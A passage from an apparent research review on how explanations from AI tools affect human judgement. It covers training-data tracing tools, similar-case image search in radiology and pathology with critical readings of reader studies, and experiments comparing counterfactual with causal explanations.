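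*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a language model's training data for text that matches its answer word for word, and does not estimate influence. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public, and searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of it. The tool finds the longest matching stretches, keeps those that are long and contain uncommon words (about 23 for an answer of 460 tokens), and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches, highlights them in the answer, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

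In one example, OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in a web page that the user could open. Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest using the tool to check facts this way, but warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A common falsehood would match the training data just as well as a fact, so a user who took the highlight as confirmation would be making the same mistake as the people who accepted a wrong dog breed because the neighbours looked right.

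In their evaluation, one expert rated the top five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3, and the first document averaged 1.90. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains a language model to identify the source of its own answers as it produces them. Its evaluation measured how often the model identified the right source. Neither evaluation tested whether this information helped users.

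The closest evidence from studies of people concerns tools that show sources from outside the training data. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in a language model's answers to scholarly questions beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments and reports that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support an answer only weakly.

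Two short searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that measured whether seeing influential cases or matching training documents helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A search for user studies of training data attribution returned only the two by Elisa Nguyen and colleagues. A search for user tests of tracing tools published since April 2025 returned only studies of retrieved sources or of trust in general.

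## Do searches for similar past cases help doctors diagnose?

A doctor who is unsure about a scan or tissue sample will often look for a similar one with a known diagnosis, in a textbook, on a website or by asking a colleague. Hospitals hold millions of old examinations that could serve the same purpose. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the gap*, a review of search tools for radiology, that doctors can usually search these archives only by the words in past reports, which are often incomplete. Similar-image retrieval lets doctors search with the image instead.

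The interfaces described so far mostly showed pictures to support a label a classifier had already given. A search tool usually gives no label, so its results are the AI advice. A list with a sarcoidosis case at the top, for example, suggests that the patient has sarcoidosis. Most researchers have measured whether doctors' diagnoses improve with such a tool, but not how often the results lead a doctor away from a correct diagnosis.

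### How the search works

Three of the studies below tested Similar Patient Search, a lung tool from Siemens Healthineers. *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. The radiologist outlines a suspicious area on one slice of a CT scan (a stack of X-ray cross-sections), and a neural network turns the slice and the outline into an embedding. The software then measures the straight-line distance between this embedding and those of 13,658 areas that an expert had outlined in the scans of 621 patients, who between them had 69 lung diseases. The radiologist gets a list of the eight diseases with the closest matches, with similar images for each. One more click opens a textbook entry on the disease's typical signs, its clinical features and the conditions it resembles. An experiment with this tool therefore tests the combined effect of the images, the ranked list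 of diagnoses and the textbook.

Search results can only be as good as the stored cases. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues want every stored diagnosis to be reliably confirmed, for instance by a tissue sample, because a similar-looking case with a wrong diagnosis would mislead doctors. A disease that is missing from the database cannot appear in the results. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, point out that the Siemens database has no normal scans, so a search on a healthy lung returns diseased ones. This did no harm in their study, because the two trainee radiologists recognised every healthy scan.

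Larger databases need a faster search method. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that searches more than five billion small patches cut from 6,542 CT scans, too many to compare one by one while a doctor waits. The tool first estimates which three of 19 lung patterns the outlined area most probably shows. One such pattern is honeycombing, in which scarred lung fills with small cysts. For each of the three patterns, the tool then searches a separate index that groups nearby embeddings together, so it compares only a small part of the database. The search takes about a second.

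### Does the search find the right kind of tissue?

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. A scanned slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, and a tumour 100 pixels across covers only a millionth of it. A pathologist who finds the right old slide through its report may still have to hunt for the relevant spot. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a Google tool that cuts slides into patches and stores an embedding for each. The researchers had trained its network on photographs of people, animals and objects, not pathology slides.

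Two pathologists then scored a mix of patches that SMILY returned and random patches, without knowing which were which. For prostate tissue, a patch scored 100 if it shared a feature such as a nerve or an artery with the query, and 0 if it did not. SMILY's results averaged 62.1 and the random patches 26.8. For breast, colon and prostate tissue together, the averages were 57.8 and 18.3.

For prostate cancer, the pathologists used a finer scale. A patch scored 50 if it matched the query only on whether there was a tumour, 75 if it also matched the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks, and 100 if it shared a tissue feature as well. SMILY's results averaged 61.0 and the random patches 30.0. With an average of 61, many of SMILY's results could have had the wrong grade, which matters because the grade largely decides the treatment.

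A larger test used patches that pathologists had already labelled. SMILY returned at least one patch with the right feature among its first five results in 62.0% of searches, against 44.2% for an older method based on hand-designed image features and 28.3% for random choice. Some of its failures were near misses, such as returning a vein instead of an artery. These tests show that the search finds related tissue much better than chance. Nobody made a diagnosis in them, so they don't show whether the results would help a pathologist make one.

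### Letting pathologists choose the kind of similarity

Two tissue samples can be similar in their glands, cells, staining or organ of origin, and which similarity matters depends on the case. For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues spent several months with three pathologists designing ways to guide the image search tool SMILY. The pathologists wanted to choose which feature the software compared, and to see the most similar pictures from each possible diagnosis so that they would be less likely to miss one.

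The researchers built three main tools. One lets the user crop the picture to limit the search to that area. Another lets the user mark good results and ask for more like them. The third is a set of sliders that let the user ask for more or less of a medical concept, such as fused glands, which help distinguish one grade of prostate cancer from the next.

The sliders work by moving the query through the embedding space. Pathologists first label some pictures as showing fused glands or not, and a simple classifier finds the boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary, V, points towards pictures with fused glands. When the user sets the slider to 0.5, the software searches from

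q′ = q + 0.5 × V

where q is the embedding of the patient's picture. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, with q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) and V = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The new query is (0.5, 0.5, 0.8). A stored picture with fused glands at (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) was 0.44 from the old query and is 0.14 from the new one. A picture without them at (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) was 0.14 away and is now 0.59 away, so the two change places in the ranking. About 20 labelled pictures were enough to find a direction close to the one that all the labels gave.

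Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images that had drawn conflicting diagnoses in the past. They used the steerable version for three images and an ordinary ranked grid of similar pictures for the other three. All 12 preferred the steerable version. On seven-point scales, they rated the pictures they found with it as more useful (4.7 against 3.7, p = 0.025) and the effort as lower (2.8 against 3.3). They also rated it higher on capability, which Cai and colleagues treat as one part of trust (6.0 against 4.7), and on benevolence, roughly its concern for the user's interests (5.8 against 2.6).

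Neither their diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor their confidence improved measurably. The paper describes this as a gain in usefulness without a loss of accuracy, but with 36 readings per version, the experiment could have missed a sizeable gain or loss in accuracy. Both versions were search tools, so the experiment also can't show whether either is better than no search.

The pathologists found uses for the tools that the designers had not planned. When the results looked odd, they cropped out a suspect feature and searched again to find out whether that feature had skewed the results or they had missed something themselves. This is a useful check on the advice, but other uses were riskier. When more of the pictures showed the diagnosis they suspected, some pathologists took this as a sign that they were right. But when a user marks results and asks for more like them, the software averages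 the embeddings of the marked pictures and drops the patient's picture from the query. Someone who marks several grade 3 cancers will then tend to get more grade 3 cancers, whatever the patient has. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could show users searches they have not tried.

### Skin images against probabilities

In *Diagnostic accuracy of content-based dermatoscopic image retrieval with deep classification features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of using a neural network to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. One was the network's own prediction. For the other, they used the network's embeddings to find the most similar stored photographs and took the most common diagnosis among them. They measured how well each method separated malignant from benign lesions by the chance that a randomly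 chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one. On three collections of images, this was 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 with the 16 most similar photographs, and 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 with the network's prediction. The retrieved photographs therefore held about as much information about the diagnosis as the prediction did, and the researchers thought the photographs might help clinicians more.

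Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues tested clinicians the following year in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). The 302 participants, from 41 countries, diagnosed each lesion, saw one form of AI support and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the support showed the probability of each of seven diagnoses, but did not improve when it showed similar images with their diagnoses.

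If retrieval from the embedding was about as accurate as the network's prediction, as the 2019 results suggest, the clinicians probably failed to extract the information from the pictures. A clinician can read probabilities at a glance, but she has to compare each photograph with the lesion and weigh up the diagnoses, on a small screen if she is using a phone. She may also pay most attention to the pictures that agree with her first answer. The small number of possible diagnoses may matter too. Clinicians could already name all seven, so the pictures could not suggest a disease they had never considered.

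The gain from probabilities also depends on how good the network is. When the researchers made the AI's support faulty, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

### Six reader studies in radiology

Between 2021 and 2025, six studies compared the diagnoses doctors made from scans with and without a search tool. Doctors who interpret scans for an experiment are called readers. Five of the studies covered mainly interstitial lung diseases, a large group of conditions, many of them rare, that inflame and scar the lungs. In the study by Haubold and colleagues and in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021), readers without the tool had nothing else to consult. Röhrich and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues let readers use books and websites throughout, as they would at work.

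Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) did too, in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, a study of MRI scans of growths in and around the eye. They put Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, in the same group. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses over all readings. For Böttcher and colleagues, it includes only the scans that the same two residents (doctors training as radiologists) read both ways.

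| Study | Other references without the tool | Readers | Scans | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | None | 3 medical students | 50 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | None | 3 residents | 50 | 60.7 | 93.3 |
| Haubold and colleagues | None | 5 residents | 50 | 18.4 | 33.6 |
| Choe and colleagues | Yes | 8 doctors | 80 | 46.1 | 60.9 |
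| Röhrich and colleagues | Yes | 8 radiologists | 108 | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Böttcher and colleagues | Yes | 2 residents | 14 | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| Rumberger and colleagues | Yes | 36 radiologists | 48 | 63.2 | 73.6 |

The largest gains come from one study in which readers had nothing else to consult. When readers could use their usual references, the gains range from 2 to 15 percentage points.

### When readers had nothing else to consult

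In the study by Pogarell and colleagues, the students and residents first read all 50 scans unaided, then read them again two months later, in random order, with the Siemens tool. The first time, the students recognised the main pattern in 60% of cases but named the right disease in only 30%. With the tool, they recognised the pattern in 83% and named the disease in 85%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from help in linking a pattern to the diseases that cause it, which a textbook also provides. This may be why a search helped here and not in dermatology, since 24 diseases, some very rare, are much harder to keep in mind than seven.

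Several features of the study favoured the tool. The researchers chose diagnoses that its database covered and picked representative scans by hand. Readers knew each patient's main symptoms and whether the patient smoked, and could filter the tool's results by these facts. A diagnosis counted as right if any of up to three suggestions was correct, but this made little difference, because a stricter score that penalised extra suggestions rose almost as much (from 26.0% to 81.3% for the students).

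Haubold and colleagues tested a prototype of the same tool and got much lower figures, with residents still missing two thirds of the diagnoses when they used it. These residents had 6 to 26 months of experience with CT scans and knew only each patient's age and sex. The residents in the study by Pogarell and colleagues had trained for at least three years.

Readers who see the same scans twice may improve just because they learned something in between. To check this, Haubold and colleagues had three of the residents read the scans again a year later, first without the tool and then with it. Scores did not rise significantly without the tool but rose again with it, so the improvement was probably not just due to practice. But the researchers say their study cannot show whether the tool is better than some well-written books.

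### When readers kept their usual references

Choe and colleagues tested software that compared each scan with a database of 288 patients who had one of four lung diseases, and showed the three most similar. Readers' diagnostic accuracy was 46.1% without the tool (95% confidence interval 37.1 to 55.3) and 60.9% with it (51.8 to 69.3). They also agreed with each other more often when using it. According to *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the readers ranged from chest specialists to doctors outside radiology. However, the test scans came from the search database, and Böttcher and colleagues note that software tends to do better on cases it has already processed. Readers also always read the scans without the tool first, then with it only two weeks later.

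Röhrich and colleagues had two radiologists read each of 108 scans without the tool and two others read it with the tool, so nobody read the same scan twice. Their summary gives "overall" accuracy as 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it (p = 0.083), but these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Radiologists did that in 44% of readings without the tool, presumably the harder ones, and in 72% with it, so the second group probably contains more easy cases. Over all readings, accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it, which is hardly a difference.

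Böttcher and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.302) and is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different patients. The two residents diagnosed one set of 14 patients without the tool, scoring 35.7%, and a different set with the tool optional, scoring 53.6%. They had already scored 53.6% the first time they read that second set. They read the first set both without the tool and with it optional, six weeks apart, and went from 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 to 13, with all three extra correct diagnoses coming from one resident. Böttcher and colleagues conclude that the tool improves accuracy, but their data are far too thin to support that.

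Rumberger and colleagues ran the study with the strongest design. Each of the 36 radiologists read eight different scans, four with the tool and four without, and half started with the tool. A specialist who did not know which diagnoses were made with the tool judged whether each was close enough to lead to the right treatment. The radiologists got 91 of 144 diagnoses right without the tool and 106 of 144 with it (p = 0.049). By a rough calculation, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 20 percentage points.

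The paper gives more prominence to a different comparison, in which accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary references only, 70.6% with the search tool only and 83.3% with both. These groups depended on what the radiologists chose to use. Without the tool, they looked nothing up in 43 of the 144 readings and got about 80% of those right, judging by the published counts. Leaving out these easy cases makes the ordinary references look worse than they are. With the tool, radiologists looked something up in 92% of readings, including many easy ones. The ten-point difference in accuracy between having the tool and not having it is the fairer estimate of its effect.

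### Beginners, experts and time

Pogarell and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the gap between beginners and doctors with some training. Students with the tool did better than residents without it (85% against 61%) and came within eight points of residents who had it (93%). The gap narrowed partly because residents at 93% had little room left to improve. Rumberger and colleagues also report that inexperienced radiologists gained most, but they calculated this by comparing the references that readers chose to use. By the same method, senior radiologists improved from 41% to 77%, while other fully qualified radiologists fell from 59% to 53%. These groups are small, and the pattern is hard to explain.

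There is little evidence about true specialists. The expert in the study by Böttcher and colleagues worked only with the tool, so there are no results without it for comparison. The expert found the search results relevant for 27 of 28 scans, and the two residents found them relevant in about half of their searches. Perhaps experts can see more easily than beginners how a similar case is useful. If so, beginners may gain mainly from the list of diseases and the textbook, and experts from the pictures, though nobody has tested the parts separately.

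Whether a search saves time depends on what it replaces. The residents in Haubold and colleagues' study, who had nothing else to consult in the first round, took 22% longer with the tool. The difference shrank to 7% in the second half of the scans as the residents got used to the software. The radiologists in Röhrich and colleagues' study, who would otherwise have turned to books and websites, were 31% faster with the tool after adjustment for differences between readers and for whether they looked anything up. However, they read the scans with the tool 9 to 15 months after the others and had more experience by then. In Rumberger and colleagues' study, which had a balanced design, average reading time was almost the same with the tool (257 seconds) as without it (260 seconds).

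### When the retrieved cases have another diagnosis

Scans of different diseases can look very similar, so a search will often return patients who had a different disease. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports tests of a 2025 system that compares whole lungs. The five closest cases agreed with the query on whether the patient had an interstitial disease 94% of the time for patients who did and 64% of the time for patients with other lung diseases. This test used only 25 queries and a very broad label. Böttcher and colleagues measured whether a result shared at least one visible pattern with the outlined area, which is a much weaker match than sharing a disease. The first result did so in about three quarters of searches, and the second in only a third.

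Search results that mix several diseases may be less dangerous than the neighbours that misled people about dog breeds. Those neighbours all came from the class the classifier had named, while a search tool lists several diseases side by side, much like the pictures from rival bird species in *PCNN*, so a doctor can see that the case is ambiguous. But she can still choose the wrong disease, and a beginner may take the top entry as the answer.

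Haubold and colleagues discuss this danger and conclude that it had no major effect, because no resident scored worse with the tool. A total can hide losses, however. The study also reports how consistent each resident was between the two rounds, as a kappa value, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the values refer to whether each scan was diagnosed correctly, only one combination of gains and losses fits each resident's figures:

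| Resident | Correct without the tool | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 23 |

On this reconstruction, the residents corrected 56 of the 204 diagnoses they had first got wrong, and switched to a wrong answer on 18 of the 46 they had first got right. The tool may not have caused all 18 switches, because people who read difficult scans twice, three months apart, will change some answers anyway, and a few of the first answers were probably lucky guesses. But although the tool raised every resident's total, it may have led some of them to abandon correct diagnoses, especially resident 2, who gained seven correct diagnoses and lost six.

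Rumberger and colleagues saw something similar. Five of their 36 radiologists were less accurate with the tool, and readers diagnosed nine of the 48 scans less accurately with it. For three scans, two of the three readers without the tool were right, but none of the three with it were. With so few readers per scan, chance would produce some reversals. The researchers did not examine whether confusing results caused the lower accuracy, and they found no clear link between how well the search worked for a disease and how well readers diagnosed it. They suggest showing how certain each match is and highlighting the areas that made the scans similar.

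### What radiologists still need

In their review, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, who include a senior member of the eye and orbit study, list several needs that current tools do not meet. Most tools measure similarity in one fixed way, although its meaning depends on the task. A radiologist cares about a growth's shape when making a diagnosis and its change in size when monitoring treatment. In an emergency, its location may matter most. The refinement tools for SMILY let pathologists choose the kind of similarity when they searched in 2019, so the reviewers' claim that no existing system lets clinicians do this is too strong. However, the radiology tools in the six reader studies offered little beyond a choice of area and some filters.

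Most tools also compare single examinations, while radiologists often judge a disease by how it develops. The review proposes searching for patients whose series of scans changed in a similar way, so that a doctor could see what happened to them next. The nearest test set, TemMed-Bench, uses only pairs of images. The review also calls for tools that combine images with laboratory results and medical records, and that work across hospitals with different scanners and patients. In the experiment by Pogarell and colleagues, readers could filter by symptoms and smoking. The results suggest that such information could make a large difference, but the experiment did not test the filters separately.

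Pogarell and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues both used a commercially available Siemens product, which contradicts the review's claim that no commercial search system exists for clinical radiology. Still, routine use seems to be rare, and the review gives plausible reasons, including a shortage of databases with confirmed diagnoses and unclear rules for approving such tools.

### Neighbouring cases as training for a new tool

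Similar cases can also teach health professionals about an AI tool before they rely on it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, using a neural network that judged how well stroke patients performed rehabilitation exercises. While learning the system, the professionals could explore a patient's nearest neighbours in the network's training data. They then relied on the AI more appropriately, with more right decisions and fewer wrong ones, than when they had only feature-based explanations while deciding.

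The comparison changed both the kind of explanation and when people saw it, so the benefit may have come from the extra practice rather than the neighbours. Even so, training avoids one problem of the clinical searches, because people exploring neighbours can take time to learn where a model tends to fail before a patient is waiting for a diagnosis. Researchers have also tried this with heart traces.

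## Why were counterfactual explanations expected to suit human thinking, and do they?

A doctor who compares her patient's scan with similar ones has to work out which differences matter. A counterfactual explanation identifies one. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant would have been approved if 28% of her income had gone to debt payments instead of 42%.

Researchers have published more than 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, and most have assumed that people would find them natural. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers, of which only 21% included tests with users. The case for counterfactuals combines three claims: that people think about explanations in contrasts, that they find counterfactuals easy to understand, and that counterfactuals improve their decisions. Psychologists have good evidence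 for the first claim, but the evidence is mixed on the second and limited on the third.

### Why this and not that?

The most influential argument that counterfactual explanations suit human thinking came from the computer scientist Tim Miller in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people who ask "why P?" mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. P is the fact, and Q is the foil, the outcome they had expected. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" needs a different answer depending on whether the asker expected her to leave it closed, expected her to open the window, or expected Michael to open it.

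Miller adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that such questions are easier to answer than a request for a complete explanation, because the explainer needs only a difference between the fact and the foil. The bank would have to go through all five features to explain the applicant's score of 36 in full, but it can explain why the advice was to refuse rather than approve just by naming a change that would add the missing 14 points.

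The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive, and argues that older theories of explanation could accommodate contrasts anyway. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports his objection but still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, partly because they are simpler to generate than an account of the whole model.

Even if Miller is right about contrasts, it doesn't follow that explanations should take the form "if X had been different", because a causal explanation can also answer a contrastive question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank some water. "Because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. "Because he hates tea" does the reverse. Both explanations are causal, and each works only when it addresses the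 right foil, meaning the alternative the question asks about.

A counterfactual has the advantage of stating its foil ("the advice would have been to approve"). For a loan, the foil is obvious because there are only two outcomes. With 200 species of bird, the software has to guess which alternative the user has in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) observes that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow and not a magpie than why it is a crow and not an emu. An explanation that contrasts the crow with the emu may be true and easy to read but useless to someone who wanted to know why the bird isn't a magpie.

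Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made a more practical argument in 2017. A bank that refuses a loan could tell the applicant about a change that would have led to approval, without disclosing how its model works. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), which builds on this work, adds that such explanations fit the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law.

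This argument applies to the applicant, who wants a different result. The loan officer has to judge whether the refusal is sound, and she can't judge whether 28% is a sensible cutoff just from knowing that the model would have approved the loan at that figure. A counterfactual might help her if the change were absurd, for example if asking for a larger loan turned the refusal into an approval.

### Two possibilities at once

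*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) sets out the psychologist Ruth Byrne's account of how people imagine events turning out differently. On this account, people tend to mentally undo some parts of what happened more than others. People explaining a car crash tend to name a strong cause, such as a drunk driver, but when they imagine how it might not have happened, they tend to change a background condition, such as the victim's route home. Warren and colleagues add that people seldom spontaneously change things that vary on a scale, such as time or speed. A program that searches for counterfactuals follows the model's arithmetic, so it may well change a feature that a person would not think to change.

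Byrne also argues that causal and counterfactual statements lead people to picture different things. Someone who hears "I got high marks because I had extra time" at first pictures only that situation, with extra time and high marks. Someone who hears "if I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" pictures both that situation and the real one, with neither. This account fits eye-tracking results in which people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both situations, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at the picture of the facts.

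This theory suggests that counterfactuals should help people more, because holding two possibilities in mind gives them more to reason with. But it also implies that counterfactuals take more mental effort than a short "because" explanation. Miller claims that contrastive explanations are less demanding than a complete account of the causes, but software rarely offers one.

Warren and colleagues review some earlier experiments that point the same way. In one, people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a change to the inputs would alter a system's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because working out a counterfactual is harder than reading one.

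People also produce causal explanations more readily than counterfactual ones. In a study that Warren and colleagues cite, people reflecting on an imagined bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. This counts against the idea that counterfactuals are the natural way to explain something. It doesn't show which kind is more useful to receive, since people may benefit from explanations that few would think to give.

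### Predicting what an app will decide

Warren and colleagues compared the two kinds directly. Their 127 online participants tested SafeLimit, an app that supposedly judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. In the training phase, participants guessed the app's decision for 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. In the test phase, they guessed for 40 new people without feedback.

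The groups read different text with the answers during training. The counterfactual group (41 people) read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The causal group (43) read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group (43) read only "John is over the limit". The table shows each group's average accuracy over both phases and its ratings of the explanations and the app.

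| Group | Guesses correct | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003), by about four questions in 80, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group (p = 0.245). It gave significantly higher satisfaction and trust ratings than the causal group. Warren and colleagues worry that people who like an explanation without learning more from it may come to trust a system more than they should.

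The ratings suggest that people disliked the causal statements more than they liked the counterfactual ones. Neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of people who saw no explanation, and the causal group's were the lowest. The causal statement "because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual "3 units instead of 4" adds a second number and shows roughly where the limit lies. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the causal statements gave people nothing new. Their experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the counterfactual form from the effect of the extra information.

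The experiment also compared categorical features with numerical ones. Participants guessed better when they had to consider gender or whether the stomach was full or empty, which have two values each, than when they had to consider weight or duration. In the test phase they improved on the two-valued features but not on the three numerical ones. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters more than the type of feature, since the materials contained 60 durations and 36 weights.

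They conclude that software should use features with categories when it can, for instance by advising someone to move from a bad credit rating to a good one instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. By that standard, "28% instead of 42%" is the harder kind of counterfactual for the loan officer. But participants learned the two-valued features better whichever explanation they saw, even when they saw none. The experiment therefore shows that such features are easier to learn, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals about them work especially well.

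### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments that matched the explanations more closely. For example, one group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, while the other read that she was under it because she had drunk little. Neither version contained a new number. About half of the participants used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with different labels, so that units of alcohol became pH and gender became an air pollution rating. This gave people the same problem with or without everyday knowledge to help them.

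In each experiment, participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones (p < 0.001), but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactuals (p = 0.71). Accuracy depended more on knowing the subject. It was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. The preference for counterfactuals was about the same for both subjects, so it apparently doesn't depend on background knowledge.

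In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations now matched the app's correct decisions more often than those who had seen causal ones (p < 0.03). Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals help people more with their own decisions because people normally use them to plan what to do next time.

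The results for individual cases weaken this finding. The counterfactual group did better on eight of the 16 cases and worse on six. It was about 15 percentage points more accurate on safe cases and about eight points less accurate on unsafe ones (midpoints of the published confidence intervals). Celar and Byrne think explanations have more effect when they mention a bad outcome, which counterfactuals do for safe cases and causal statements do for unsafe ones.

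A simpler reading is that the counterfactual group became more willing in general to drive or handle the chemical. Participants saw no explanations for the new cases, and each had earlier read explanations of both safe and unsafe ones. If the counterfactual group was right more often on safe cases and wrong more often on unsafe ones, this willingness would account for most of the difference between the groups, much as explanation A shifted the loan officer's decisions. The group may also have become slightly better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. The overall gain of three or four points also counts both kinds of error equally, although driving over the limit is far worse than taking a taxi unnecessarily.

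In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the apps always gave a wrong decision and a wrong explanation. New cases then tested whether people would repeat the apps' mistakes. For alcohol, participants agreed with the wrong decisions 42% of the time when predicting the app's decision and 43% when deciding for themselves. For chemicals, the figures were 52% and 53%, about what guessing would produce. People who knew something about drinking and driving rated the faulty explanations as less helpful and relied on their own knowledge. The form of the explanation did not significantly affect ratings or agreement in either experiment.

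Celar and Byrne acknowledge that an app that is always wrong is easy to detect, and people in these experiments never saw the app's advice while deciding. The results show what people learned from explained cases, but they can't show whether a counterfactual would help someone reject a particular piece of bad advice.

### Which kind people prefer, and when

Outside these two apps, the preference for counterfactuals is less consistent. Trapp and colleagues studied smart buildings, where simple rules control lamps, speakers and blinds and sometimes surprise the people inside. Their software looks for the smallest change that would have produced the outcome the user expected, and favours changes the user can make. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six confusing scenes in a home and an office. After each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual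 one and no explanation.

Participants had no clear overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of the counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, which fits Byrne's view that counterfactuals take more effort, but preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation gave them a way to do it.

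As in the first SafeLimit experiment, the causal and counterfactual explanations did not always carry the same information. In one scene, the causal explanation was that a speaker remained off "because no rule was executed", which explains very little. The counterfactual was that the speaker would be on if there was no meeting going on. The study had 17 participants and no significance tests, so it can only suggest when each kind suits people.

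A larger study conflicts with the SafeLimit ratings. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of a car in traffic and explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers asked for several kinds of explanation, including what had influenced the car, why it had acted as it did to reach its goal, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations. The counterfactual ones were longer and got slightly but reliably lower quality ratings than those about influences or goals. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions, and it made no difference whether the writers had thought a person or a computer was driving.

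Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals do well when a system applies simple rules, as SafeLimit does, and less well when people see the system as pursuing a goal. That is plausible, but the request for counterfactuals may have put these explanations at a disadvantage. Writers had to "describe changes to the scenario" rather than explain anything, and some struggled to think of a change. Someone who writes "if there were no pedestrians, the car could have sped up" has followed the instruction but only hinted at why the car stopped.

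Gyevnar and colleagues also overstate the earlier evidence. They cite Celar and Byrne's work as an example of counterfactuals helping people predict a system's behaviour better, but people in that work predicted equally well with causal explanations. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant.

### Mistaking the model for the world

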